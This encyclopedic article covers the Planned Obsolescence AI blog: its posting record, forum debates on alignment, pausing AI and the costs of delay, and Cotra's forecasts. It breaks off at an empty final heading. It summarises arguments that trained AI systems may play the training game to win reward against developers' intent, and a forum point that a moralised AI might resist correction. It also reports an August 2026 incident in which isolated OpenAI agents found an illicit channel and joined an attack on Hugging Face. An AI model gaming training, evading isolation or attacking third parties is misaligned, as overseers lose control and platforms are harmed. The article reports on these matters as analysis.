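# Planned Obsolescence: how Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper's AI blog was received and used

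## The blog, its authors and its posting record from 2023 to 2026

Planned Obsolescence is a blog about the future of artificial intelligence and its risks. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher and grantmaker, and Kelsey Piper, a journalist, launched it in 2023. Its tagline is "Thinking ahead to a future where AI decides everything", and Cotra's opening post, *What we're doing here*, describes its purpose in almost the same words. The blog is small, with sixteen posts by the end of 2024, none in 2025 and at least seven in 2026. Most of the first sixteen take less than ten minutes to read aloud.

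When the blog began, Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). She studied when extremely powerful AI might arrive and what dangers it might bring, and she also ran grant programmes for AI safety research. Piper wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Both already had readers. Cotra's best-known earlier work was a long 2020 report that estimated when transformative AI might arrive, partly by comparing the computation needed to train it with the computation in biological brains. Someone who cites "Cotra" on AI timelines may well mean that report and may never have read the blog.

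Much of the early writing was about AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. One of the first posts was about whether the word should also cover doing good in general, which forum readers argued about. A good part of the visible response came from two websites. LessWrong is a discussion forum on reasoning and AI risk that many AI safety researchers read. The EA Forum is the main discussion forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Blog posts are often cross-posted to these sites, which means they are copied there in full so that members can vote and comment on them. The votes add up to a score called karma, and votes from members of high standing count for more. Karma measures approval among forum users, not the number of readers, and is weak evidence of what anyone else thought.

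### The launch

That limit matters here because Cotra and Piper were mostly writing for people outside LessWrong and the EA Forum. They announced the blog on both forums, and in the EA Forum announcement they said they had thought a fair bit about the biggest technical and policy challenges in making AI go well, but that much of this thinking "isn't written up, or is embedded in long technical reports". They wanted the blog to make that thinking accessible to a broader audience, although they hoped some forum members would find some of the posts interesting. The reception on the two forums is the easiest part of the record to find, but it is rather weak evidence of whether the blog reached its intended readers.

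Seven posts went up at once. The list that Cotra and Piper gave in the announcement starts with *What we're doing here* and *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*. Three of the posts that follow make a connected argument:

- *Situational awareness*: an AI system that understands precisely how people will evaluate it, and what behaviour they want to see, will earn more reward in training than a system that does not.
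- *Playing the training game*: developers are therefore creating an incentive for AI systems to make their behaviour look as desirable as possible, and to disregard what people intended wherever that conflicts with getting more reward.
- *Training AIs to help us align AIs*: if people can accurately recognise good alignment research when they see it, they could still get useful research out of such systems, even systems that are playing the training game.

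*Alignment researchers disagree a lot* came next and warned researchers that their colleagues may hold radically different assumptions. The seventh post was probably *The ethics of AI red-teaming*, since it comes next in the blog's podcast feed. It is a very short piece in favour of studying what spam bots can and can't do.

Unusually for 2023, every post came with an audio version in a synthetic copy of its author's voice. Cotra and Piper made these with Descript Overdub, a program that learns to imitate a speaker from recordings. On the podcast feed, Planned Obsolescence is titled "AI-Generated Audio", with a request that listeners excuse any stiltedness because the AI is still learning. The red-teaming piece lasts two and a half minutes and *Playing the training game* just under eight, which suggests how far Cotra and Piper had moved from long technical reports.

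### Cross-posting

One EA Forum reader hoped every post would be copied to the forum, because they liked it there and disliked having to check different external blogs. One of the authors replied that they were "aiming for a pretty high post volume", so copying everything over had seemed a bad idea, but that they could reconsider if there were a lot of demand. Another reader suggested a monthly forum post with links to everything new, and thought a blog that never cross-posted would get fewer readers.

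The blog did not end up posting at a high volume. After the seven launch posts, it published seven more by October 2023 and then almost stopped. Copying those seven to the forum over the rest of the year probably would not have flooded it.

By January 2026 the forum's staff had taken over cross-posting the blog. Planned Obsolescence returned that month with a post whose forum copy opens with a note saying that the Forum team cross-posted it with the author's permission, and that the author "may not see or respond to comments". The next forecasting post and a March follow-up carry the same note on the forum. The staff also added a machine-written summary as a comment under each of the two January posts.

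This arrangement gets the essays in front of forum members without extra work for Cotra, but it also means that a criticism left unanswered in a comment thread doesn't show that she had no answer. Under the copy of the Planned Obsolescence forecasts for 2026, for instance, one reader greeted Cotra by name and offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, on terms that would suit them both. The note above had warned that she might never see the offer.

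### The posting record

For its first years the blog ran on Ghost, a publishing platform. The podcast feed preserves the order of the 2023 posts but not their dates. Between the launch and October, Cotra and Piper wrote on topics including a pause in AI development, the costs of caution, and surprising progress in language models. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, contributed as a guest. On 10 October 2023 Cotra published *Scale, schlep, and systems*. "Schlep" is her word for the tedious work of turning a language model into a usable product, and she expected rapid progress in this work and rapid growth in the models' size.

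She then published nothing on the blog for almost 27 months. The only new posts in that time were two from 2024 by another guest, Luca Righetti, about how AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities.

There were very probably no posts at all between Righetti's second piece, on 21 November 2024, and January 2026. Ghost's *Planned Obsolescence* listing still had that piece as the newest in June 2026, and the podcast feed also ends with it. Neither would catch a post that appeared only on Substack, the newsletter platform where the blog now lives. But there is a count that would. Reletter's *Planned Obsolescence* entry, in a commercial directory of newsletters, gave 20 issues on Substack as of April 2026. Sixteen older posts plus the four known posts from January to March 2026 make exactly 20, which leaves no room for another. (This assumes that Cotra carried the whole archive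 over to Substack, and that the directory counted correctly.)

The same evidence shows that the blog moved from Ghost after 21 November 2024. Cotra announced the move in the first post of 2026, *Self-sufficient AI*, which she put on the EA Forum on 5 January (Cotra, 2026). The post opens with a new year's greeting and the news that the blog "has moved to Substack". The web address stayed the same. The announcement suggests that the move happened in early January, though she could have set up the Substack account weeks or months earlier.

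In 2023, Cotra and Piper introduced Planned Obsolescence to the EA Forum as a blog "written primarily by" the two of them. The January 2026 announcement describes it as an occasional newsletter edited by Cotra. The change may predate the announcement, since a biography of Cotra at Schmidt Sciences, a science philanthropy, from her time at Open Philanthropy describes her as running the publication and doesn't mention Piper.

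Cotra wrote all seven known posts from 2026. *Self-sufficient AI* proposes a milestone for AI progress to replace the vague term "artificial general intelligence". She then published her forecasts for the year, followed by *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, which argues that disagreements about the danger of AI are mostly about how quickly very capable AI would transform the physical world. She revisited her forecasts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* in March and *Hurtling through 2026* in August. The two most recent posts, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, respond to investigations by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do and assesses their risks.

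| Date | Post | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, at launch | *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*; *Alignment researchers disagree a lot*; *Playing the training game*; *Situational awareness*; *Training AIs to help us align AIs*; *What we're doing here*; probably *The ethics of AI red-teaming* | Cotra and Piper |
| 2023, between the launch and October (in order) | *Is it time for a pause?*; *AIs accelerating AI research*; *Continuous doesn't mean slow*; *The costs of caution*; *Could AI accelerate economic growth?*; *Language models surprised us* | Cotra and Piper, with Tom Davidson as guest |
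| 10 October 2023 | *Scale, schlep, and systems* | Cotra |
| 20 August 2024 | *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* | Luca Righetti (guest) |
| 21 November 2024 | *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* | Luca Righetti (guest) |
| 5 January 2026 (EA Forum copy) | *Self-sufficient AI* | Cotra |
| 14 January 2026 | Forecasts for 2026 | Cotra |
| 12 February 2026 | *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* | Cotra |
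| 5 March 2026 | *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* | Cotra |
| 14 August 2026 | *Hurtling through 2026* | Cotra |
| 28 August 2026 | *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* | Cotra |
| 6 November 2026 | *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* | Cotra |

The list may be missing posts from after April 2026, so the five-month gap between March and August is less certain than the one in 2025.

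### The authors' careers and the gap

The blog's decline began before Piper changed jobs. She left Vox and joined The Argument, an online magazine that Jerusalem Demsas founded, as a staff writer, and was on its launch team in August 2025. By then the blog had published nothing for about 22 months except Righetti's two guest posts. The new job could help explain why none of the known posts from 2026 are hers, but she may have stopped writing for the blog long before she took it.

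Cotra's duties fit the timing a little better. She joined the funder now called Coefficient Giving as a research analyst in July 2016, and her early projects had little to do with AI. Its profile of her mentions one on the social value of an extra unit of housing in cities like San Francisco and another on whether cage-free systems are better for hens. She later became a senior program officer and ran a $25 million funding programme for benchmarks, or standard tests, of what AI agents can do. According to METR's staff page, she led the funder's whole technical AI safety programme in 2024 and contributed to the strategy for its giving on AI in 2025.

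The cause of the gap is undocumented, and Cotra gave no reason for it when she brought the blog back. Running a grant programme may have left little time for essays, but this is a guess based on the dates, and it explains 2024 better than 2025 or the last months of 2023.

Cotra moved to METR around the time the blog returned. Rob Wiblin interviewed her on 20 October 2025 for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and in his later introduction to the episode he distinguished her current job at METR from the one she held when they recorded. In the March 2026 follow-up on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she "now" worked at METR, so she moved between late October and early March. In her forecasts of 14 January she still referred to the people at METR as "they", which is slight evidence that she revived the blog before she started there. If so, the new job did not prompt the revival,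 although it could have helped to sustain it.

Cotra has drawn on her job at METR, where she works on the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, for material for the blog. In August 2026 she was one of three investigators, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, who reported on an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Her post about it describes how 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found an illicit way to communicate, and how 700 of them joined the attack. The post got 324 likes and 45 comments on Substack, compared with 57 likes and 4 comments for *Hurtling through 2026* two weeks earlier.

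Most of that difference probably reflects interest in the incident and the investigation, which readers could also follow elsewhere. METR had published the full report that same week, and on 1 September Dwarkesh Patel (2026) released a podcast interview about it with Cotra, whom he introduced as a METR researcher and one of the report's authors. The November post is less closely connected to her employer. It discusses a METR report on how much AI has sped up research at the AI company Anthropic, but Cotra told readers that she had not worked on the report or seen the unredacted version.

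## Three essays of 2023 that forum readers argued over

Forum members argued at some length over one of Cotra's launch posts and two essays Piper wrote soon afterwards. Cotra's post was about what it means to call an AI system "aligned". Piper's essays were about whether to slow down AI development and what the drawbacks of doing so would be.

### "Aligned" and "good"

In *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, Cotra argued that even perfect alignment isn't enough to make AI good for the world. It only means that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard what their designers intend, and designers can intend bad things. For example, she wrote that if Google had perfect alignment techniques, it could ask its models to increase advertising revenue, sell its customers' private information or censor YouTube videos that criticise Xi Jinping, and they would be "fully motivated" to do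 so.

LessWrong members debated this in the comments under *New blog*, the launch announcement. The first critic agreed that "alignment" shouldn't be a word for goodness in general, but thought the border between the two was vaguer than Cotra made it sound. The critic was worried about outer alignment, which is the problem of specifying a goal that won't lead to terrible things nobody intended. (Inner alignment is a different problem: the AI may end up not even trying to pursue the goal.)

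An AI told to increase ad revenue might, if it followed the order literally, turn the whole Earth into computers that run Google's ad servers and bots that click on ads all day. Google could add that no humans may die, and that its board and chief executive must stay in control and be happy with the outcome. But an AI that was good enough at manipulating them could leave them in control in name only. The rule about deaths is also hard to write, because almost any large plan will indirectly cause somewhat more or fewer of them. If millions more people are dying, the AI should notice and stop. Ten more deaths may be normal for a complicated plan, but then Google has in effect allowed its AI to cause ten deaths for ad revenue. It's also unclear how hard the AI may push Google's users. An AI that talks all of humanity into living in pods and clicking on ads has probably failed at outer alignment,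 but one that is only as persuasive as the best human ad agencies may be fine.

The critic argued that an AI that gets all of this right is already close to understanding goodness in general. An AI limited to a very narrow domain might be an exception, but the critic thought businesses would want to use a powerful AI for much more than that.

Another commenter replied that "Google didn't want their AIs to do that". An AI that covers the Earth in ad servers or manipulates the board hasn't done what Google meant, so it isn't aligned in Cotra's sense. An aligned AI acts on its best guess about what its operators want. It will sometimes guess wrong, but it won't find creative ways to take power away from people.

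The critics accepted this, but said that such an AI must then understand goodness at least as well as Google's chief executive does, and that this understanding must hold up when a superintelligent system acts on it. They traced the confusion over the word to the belief that anyone who can build an AI that automates scientific research without catastrophe is already "90% of the way" to building a benevolent ruler. *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* describes a stronger version of this belief, the "Berkeley Model", in which teaching an AI human values is effectively necessary to prevent a takeover and effectively sufficient for a good future. According to the essay, the model's assumptions have lost support in technical research but still influence strategic discussions of AI safety.

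Cotra's defender thought the 90% claim was false and offered the average human as a counterexample. Ordinary people are not benevolent rulers and are often unsure what is good, but they keep to common-sense rules and understand goodness well enough to do science without causing catastrophes. The AI systems of 2023 already seemed to know that someone who asks for coffee doesn't want them to steal it. An AI would also need much of this understanding to be competent, for example to see why Google doesn't spy on its competitors more. On this view, the important question is whether the AI tries to do what people wanted or optimises for what they literally said while knowing that they wanted something else.

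The critics then challenged the comparison with the average human. If "science" includes building and testing nuclear weapons, nanotechnology or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), one of them wrote, the average human who does it is "unaligned". People make terrible choices when they can win great wealth and status by leading an army, or a company that builds superintelligent AI, and when they don't understand the complicated system they are acting in. Ordinary people aren't reliably unsure about morality either, since some fathers beat or even kill their children out of moral conviction. An AI trained to act morally might likewise treat correction as an attempt to trick it into acting immorally. A further comment held that people could already more or less let an AI act freely if it cared about common-sense morality for its own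 sake, so matching ordinary people was a much more demanding standard than it seemed.

Nobody in the thread answered these last comments. Cotra's side seems to have had the stronger argument about what "aligned" should mean. An AI could understand human values in fine detail and use that understanding to censor videos very effectively. The first critic conceded that if a philosophically sophisticated AI just does what corporations tell it, whatever has gone wrong isn't necessarily an alignment problem. The point about nuclear weapons also fits Cotra's thesis, because a weapons scientist can do exactly what an employer intends. It is a stronger objection to her defender's claim that an ordinary person's grasp of goodness is enough to avoid catastrophe. The ten deaths are a problem for both sides, because Google's executives have probably never decided how many accidental deaths they would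 accept for more ad revenue, and so may have no particular intention for an AI to infer.

### Whether to pause

In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and many others signed the "pause letter", an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the labs couldn't quickly agree to it.

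Piper (2023), in *Is it time for a pause?*, was sympathetic but unsure that the letter would help. If it were up to her, she wrote, she would slow AI development immediately "and then later slow down even more". She called this moment a golden age for alignment research, because researchers finally had models that were capable enough to experiment on. In her ideal world, labs would pause and test, make their models slightly bigger, and pause again. But the pause she cared about most would come later, when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans entirely obsolete, and it would last as long as alignment research needed. A pause in 2023 was mostly valuable if it helped people to recognise that moment and stop. She had four doubts about the letter:

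- Outside audits might be a better thing to ask for. Piper wanted labs to let a third party test each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities. She was "much more excited" about required audits and oversight before training than about pauses, which are hard to enforce. The least cooperative labs could simply ignore a voluntary one.
- The request might be too small. It could open the door to more ambitious efforts, or it could mislead people about how much they would have to do.
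- Labs might waste the time. If they and others used it to set binding standards and develop good tests, that "could change everything". If labs simply went back to training powerful models six months later, people might conclude that the pause had been for show.
- The letter would affect companies unevenly. Most labs couldn't train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months anyway, so OpenAI might be the only one with anything to give up. Its rivals could use the time to catch up, and OpenAI might then feel pressure to do an even larger training run than it had originally planned.

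The essay appeared on the EA Forum on 6 April and has 103 karma in a stored copy of the thread. Much of the discussion there was about an objection that wasn't on Piper's list. A commenter called Lizka relayed it from a series of tweets by Matthew Barnett, and warned that some of Barnett's claims were controversial. It is known as the hardware overhang argument, and it goes like this:

1. AI progress comes from larger training runs and from better algorithms. The letter would stop the larger runs but let the work on algorithms continue.
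2. Progress is fairly smooth at present, probably because no company can make its training runs, say, a million times larger in a short time.
3. During a ban, the size of the runs that companies could do keeps growing, while the size of the runs they actually do stays the same. Once the ban ends, the biggest companies can immediately do larger runs than anyone has done before. The longer the ban lasts, the larger the jump in AI capabilities.
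4. A sudden jump is more dangerous than gradual progress. With gradual progress, researchers can test their safety ideas on slightly more powerful models each time. After a jump, everything has to work on the first try.

One answer is to keep the ban forever, or to lift it slowly. Barnett thought this was possible in theory but very risky, because a government might lift the ban suddenly, for example if it wanted powerful AI to win a war. Barnett also expected people to keep extending the ban for fear of the jump, which would make the eventual jump larger. Lizka also passed on the argument that society can sustain only a limited amount of delay, and might do better to save it for systems that are close to being seriously dangerous.

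A reader, finnhambly, agreed with Barnett's reasoning about the six-month pause, was surprised that so many effective altruists supported the proposal, and asked for counterarguments. JP Addison thought that fiercer competition between labs was a big enough downside to make the pause not worth it. But he also hoped that the letter would help people to recognise the problem together, and ended up "like Kelsey, unsure".

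Geoffrey Miller defended the letter, though not the pause itself. He thought the letter's main benefit was to raise public awareness. It had made AI safety something that politicians, journalists and ordinary citizens could talk about without being mocked, which he thought was probably much more valuable than a six-month delay.

Miller may well be right about that, but he didn't answer Barnett's argument, and neither did anyone else in the thread. Still, the overhang argument is fairly weak against the letter itself. By Barnett's reasoning, the size of the jump depends on the length of the ban, and companies can't build up much unused capacity in six months. The argument is a more serious objection to the later, open-ended pause that Piper thought most important. Her ideal of short pauses with slightly bigger models in between would avoid most of the problem, if companies and governments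 could stick to it.

Piper didn't respond in the thread. She may never have seen it, because the Forum team was already cross-posting the blog's essays in April 2023.

### What a delay would cost

Piper's April essay said little about the people who might die during a delay. Josh Cason raised this on Twitter, asking supporters of a moratorium to think of those with terminal illnesses who didn't have time to wait. Piper thought the objection deserved "a full airing" and gave it one in *The costs of caution*, which appeared on Planned Obsolescence in May 2023.

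About 150,000 people die every day, she wrote, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. Every year five million families bury a child under five. Tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers work on such problems, but many useful questions go unstudied because there aren't enough people. If AI could do everything these researchers do, there could be hundreds of millions of AI researchers, all significantly better than the best humans. She based this partly on an estimate by Tom Davidson, the blog's guest author, that the computing power needed to train a future GPT-6 could also run tens of millions of tasks in parallel. She concluded that anyone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

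Piper still favoured delay, though her grandparents were in their nineties and she thought faster AI progress might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. The risk of a catastrophe humanity could never recover from seemed too high to her, at least unless people made much more progress in building AI safely. She also wanted people on her side to stop asking why anyone would risk the world for "trivial toys", since both the hopes and the fears rest on the belief that AI may one day do everything humans can.

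At her daily figure, about 27 million people would die in six months. That is an upper limit on the deaths a six-month delay could cause, and it is probably far too high, because even very capable AI wouldn't prevent every death from its first day.

One reader said they had thought about the question while their wife was dying, and still believed the balance favoured caution. Others disputed the size of the benefits. One expected "diminishing returns" from adding researchers, because the number of researchers often isn't what holds medicine back. The reader said scientists came up with the covid vaccine in almost no time, but human trials, manufacturing and distribution delayed its release by years.

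Davidson replied that bottlenecks would slow things down but that medicine could still jump forward by a century. If AGI arrived in 2035 and the trials and manufacturing took five years, a cure for cancer would come in 2040 instead of 2200. AI might also find ways around the bottlenecks. If it learned to verify that drugs work without human trials, regulators might change their rules, or patients might buy the drugs in countries that allowed it. For manufacturing, Davidson imagined 100 million extremely competent people working remotely on every step of making and distributing a covid vaccine. They could plan the use of every factory and truck in the United States, recruit and train new workers, and instruct them in real time.

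The arithmetic answers the covid example well, since five years of trials hardly matter next to a gain of 160 years, but it is a weaker answer to the point about diminishing returns. Trials and factories come after a discovery, but some discoveries may themselves depend on slow experiments. A treatment for ageing might need decades of observation in people, which more researchers couldn't shorten. Davidson's substitute for human trials would help here too, but Davidson didn't explain how it might work.

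Another reader, who claimed no expertise, asked why the companies that own such AI would care for the poor and the sick. The reader argued that cures for many of the worst diseases already exist but don't reach patients who can't pay. AI might go towards slightly longer lives for the rich and bigger houses for the middle classes, the reader wrote, and "power needs to shift" before poverty and global health improve. The reader asked for convincing writing that argued otherwise, and nobody in the thread offered any. Piper had written that economic progress could make medicine and food accessible to people who can't afford them now, but she hadn't said how they would get their share. If the objection is right, developing AI quickly has smaller benefits than she suggested, which strengthens her case for delay.

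Some readers doubted that there was much of a trade-off. One argued that the danger comes from language models, while useful medical AI is mostly quite different, so "you can almost have the best of both worlds" by slowing down only the dangerous kind. Someone objected that more powerful language models, if aligned, would bring benefits of their own, and delaying the models would delay those benefits too. Another reader thought AI biologists would themselves be extremely dangerous, because a system as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 is with language would already threaten civilisation. The first exchange ended when one of the two called it unproductive. By then, the reader who wanted to slow only the dangerous kind had admitted that a language model might end up automating medical research, which is roughly the case Piper was writing about. The proposal works better for narrow medical tools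 than for the hundreds of millions of artificial scientists in her essay.

The last dispute was over consent. A commenter called Akash thought Piper should have stressed that the downsides of caution are small next to the risks. He borrowed an analogy from Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, who asked whether you would board a plane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance that everyone on board would die. Another reader said the answer depends on the destination. Almost nobody would take that risk to visit a random country, but quite a few might take it to reach a utopia without disease, conflict or scarcity. This reader thought the real ethical problem is that AI progress forces everyone to board. Davidson's side of the argument about benefits doesn't answer this objection, because a large reward doesn't show that the passengers agreed to the flight.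 But people with terminal illnesses haven't agreed to a delay either, which was roughly Cason's complaint, and the commenters didn't resolve that conflict.

Philosophers have since argued for moving much faster than Piper would accept. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and found that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The paper takes a "person-affecting stance" and considers only existing people. On that view, Piper's reason for delay is much weaker, because the loss of all future generations is a large part of what makes an unrecoverable catastrophe so bad. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom as arguing for AI accelerationism, and called that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

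## The forecasting posts and how their predictions turned out

Piper's argument about delay depended on guesses about how fast AI would improve, and people had recently been bad at guessing this. Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, collected the evidence that August, with Piper as co-drafter. She concluded that machine learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people had underestimated language models in 2022 and 2023, and she expected many experts to make the same mistake again. (Superforecasters are people with a record of predicting events better than experts and the public.)

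### The surprises of 2022

Cotra's clearest numbers came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran in mid-2021 with superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind. Two of the six questions asked how well the best AI model would score on a benchmark by June 2022:

- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. Random guessing gets about 25%, and GPT-3 got 44%. The superforecasters predicted 57%, and the best model got 68%.
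- MATH consists of problems from contests for the best American high school students, who have to work out the answer instead of choosing one. The best model got about 7% when the benchmark came out in January 2021. The superforecasters predicted about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model got 50%.

One of Cotra's footnotes makes the miss on MATH look less bad. The paper with the 50% result came out on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7%, and there was an unpublished one of around 20%. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the forecast of 13% would have looked decent.

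Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. His predictions the next year, for scores in July 2023, were much better. But experts were still too cautious about less clearly defined milestones. In a mid-2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, they thought AI would need years to be able to write a high school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it a few months later.

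Cotra disclosed in another footnote that Open Philanthropy, her employer, had funded Steinhardt's contest. It had also funded the Center for AI Safety, whose head, Dan Hendrycks, was the first author of both benchmarks. The scores are easy to check, so the funding gives little reason to doubt them.

Matthew Barnett, whose overhang argument had come up under Piper's essay on the pause, thought Cotra had made MATH sound harder than it was. She had written that most college-educated adults would get well under half of the problems right, and that computer science students got between 40% and 90%. Barnett looked through the problems and found that many, perhaps most, only required plugging numbers into a known method. The students also had only an hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand. If Barnett is right, a score of 50% was less impressive than it sounded, though this doesn't change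 how far off the forecast of 13% was.

Most of the other comments were about the cost of training runs. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, experts and superforecasters had predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra thought the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A commenter called kokotajlod was "genuinely confused" by the tournament's figure, and Lukas Finnveden looked up the forecasters' reasoning. Some had argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for years, that big companies were cutting their spending, or that cheaper computation and better algorithms would offset the growth of the models. Others expected a shortage of data to keep language models small.

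Finnveden also found that the experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, while the superforecasters' rose a little. Kokotajlod saw this as evidence of groupthink among superforecasters, who had also seemed to defer to one another a lot in other conversations. The tournament is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. If anyone deferred there, it was probably the experts, since their forecasts moved further.

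It is hard to tell whether any training run crossed $1 billion by 2025. AI companies seldom publish the cost of a single run, and estimates vary widely depending on whether they include only the computation for the final run or also salaries and failed experiments. The tournament's forecast of $180 million still looks much too low. By December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualized revenue of about $30 billion, so $180 million would be a small expense for companies like these.

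### Cotra's forecasts for 2025

Cotra had ended the 2023 post by asking researchers to register predictions about what AI would be able to do in the real world, not just on benchmarks. One reader asked where to do that. A year later, the website AI Digest provided a good place with its survey about AI progress in 2025. Cotra filled it in on 13 December 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project and reported that she came third out of 421 people.

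AI Digest found most of the respondents through X and its own newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Nearly three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Third place in this group is a good result, though it covers only one year and about a dozen questions, several of them closely related.

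The median respondent was almost exactly right on two benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine learning problems, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Respondents were too cautious about Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasting 62% when the result was 82%, and somewhat too optimistic about the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. Cotra expected more progress than the median respondent. In her January 2026 review, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

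She did much worse on revenue. The survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which means their December revenue times 12. Cotra predicted about $17 billion and the median respondent predicted $16 billion, but AI Digest recorded $30.5 billion. Cotra noted that her errors were the opposite of the ones people are usually thought to make, which are underestimating progress on benchmarks and overestimating how useful AI will be in the real world.

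Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure. It put revenue at the end of 2024 at about $4.5 billion, but this relied on an OpenAI figure from August, and the true total was probably about $6.4 billion. Cotra had predicted a little under four times the survey's figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion, so the low baseline explains roughly half of her error. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about the other respondents. Many had expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion, and the companies' revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 in one year.

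### The forecasts for 2026 and the March revision

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts for the end of the year. Her median for the three companies' annualised revenue was $110 billion. She gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research, which she defined as the point where the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She also expected the longest time horizon of any AI model to reach 24 hours.

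METR's time horizon is a measure of how hard a task an AI model can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. The curve has roughly this form:

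P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, and the AI is usually several times faster. Such a horizon doesn't mean that the AI can do any two hours of office work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the human times are for someone new to the project.

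In January the record was just under five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Cotra simplified this to two doublings a year, which gave her 20 hours, then raised her estimate to 24 because progress might have sped up recently. She put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at around 40.

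Seven weeks later she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that these numbers already felt "much too conservative". METR had measured the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. METR first estimated 14.5 hours, but corrected a mistake in its analysis two days before her post. The horizon had more than doubled between models released two and a half months apart, and just one more doubling in ten months would reach her median. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, more than four times the old one.

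The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had only 19 tasks that took people more than eight hours, and for 14 of those the human time was an estimate. But Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 in at least one of six attempts, and solved four in all six. Cotra relied more on these results than on the exact figure.

Her footnotes also showed that she could have made a better forecast in January. Horizons had doubled about every four months since 2024, and every three and a half months in 2025 alone. Starting from five hours, those rates would have given her 43 or 54 hours instead of 24. The 100-hour guess is well above what any of these trends would predict.

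One reason was that she doubted the measure would keep its meaning. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but a team may finish a project that would take one person a month faster by dividing it up. Cotra suspected that most very long software projects are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If that were completely true, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work together on projects of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Her colleague Tom Cunningham had proposed measuring how long a large team would need, rather than how long one person would. He thought the time for one person could start to grow faster than exponentially.

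### How readers and other forecasters responded

The March post got 112 likes and 32 comments on Planned Obsolescence, and 64 karma on the EA Forum, where only a few people commented. One of them, Vasco Grilo, asked Cotra what she predicted for unemployment among software engineers, and quoted an argument that benchmarks overstate automation. According to that argument, if AI can do most one-hour tasks, it is odd that people still write their own emails. Possible reasons are that time horizons vary a lot between kinds of work, that many jobs need much better than 50% reliability, and that real tasks are hard to separate from one another.

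Gergely Máté raised a related problem. When an AI agent fails at a four-hour task, the company using it has to start again or give the task to a person, and both take time and money. These problems are good reasons not to read a 100-hour horizon as 100 hours of saved labour, but they don't count against Cotra's forecast, which was about the kind of task METR uses.

Other forecasters objected mainly to the 10% chance Cotra gave to automated AI research. After the January post, several told her it seemed a bit high, including some who generally expected faster progress than she did. In March she was comfortable with 10% again. She still thought automation was much more likely within three or five years than in 2026, but she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out 2026.

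Another forecaster moved in the same direction during 2026, though not necessarily because of Cotra. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from its author's earlier estimate of about 15%. The author also expected a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

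### How the 2026 forecasts stand

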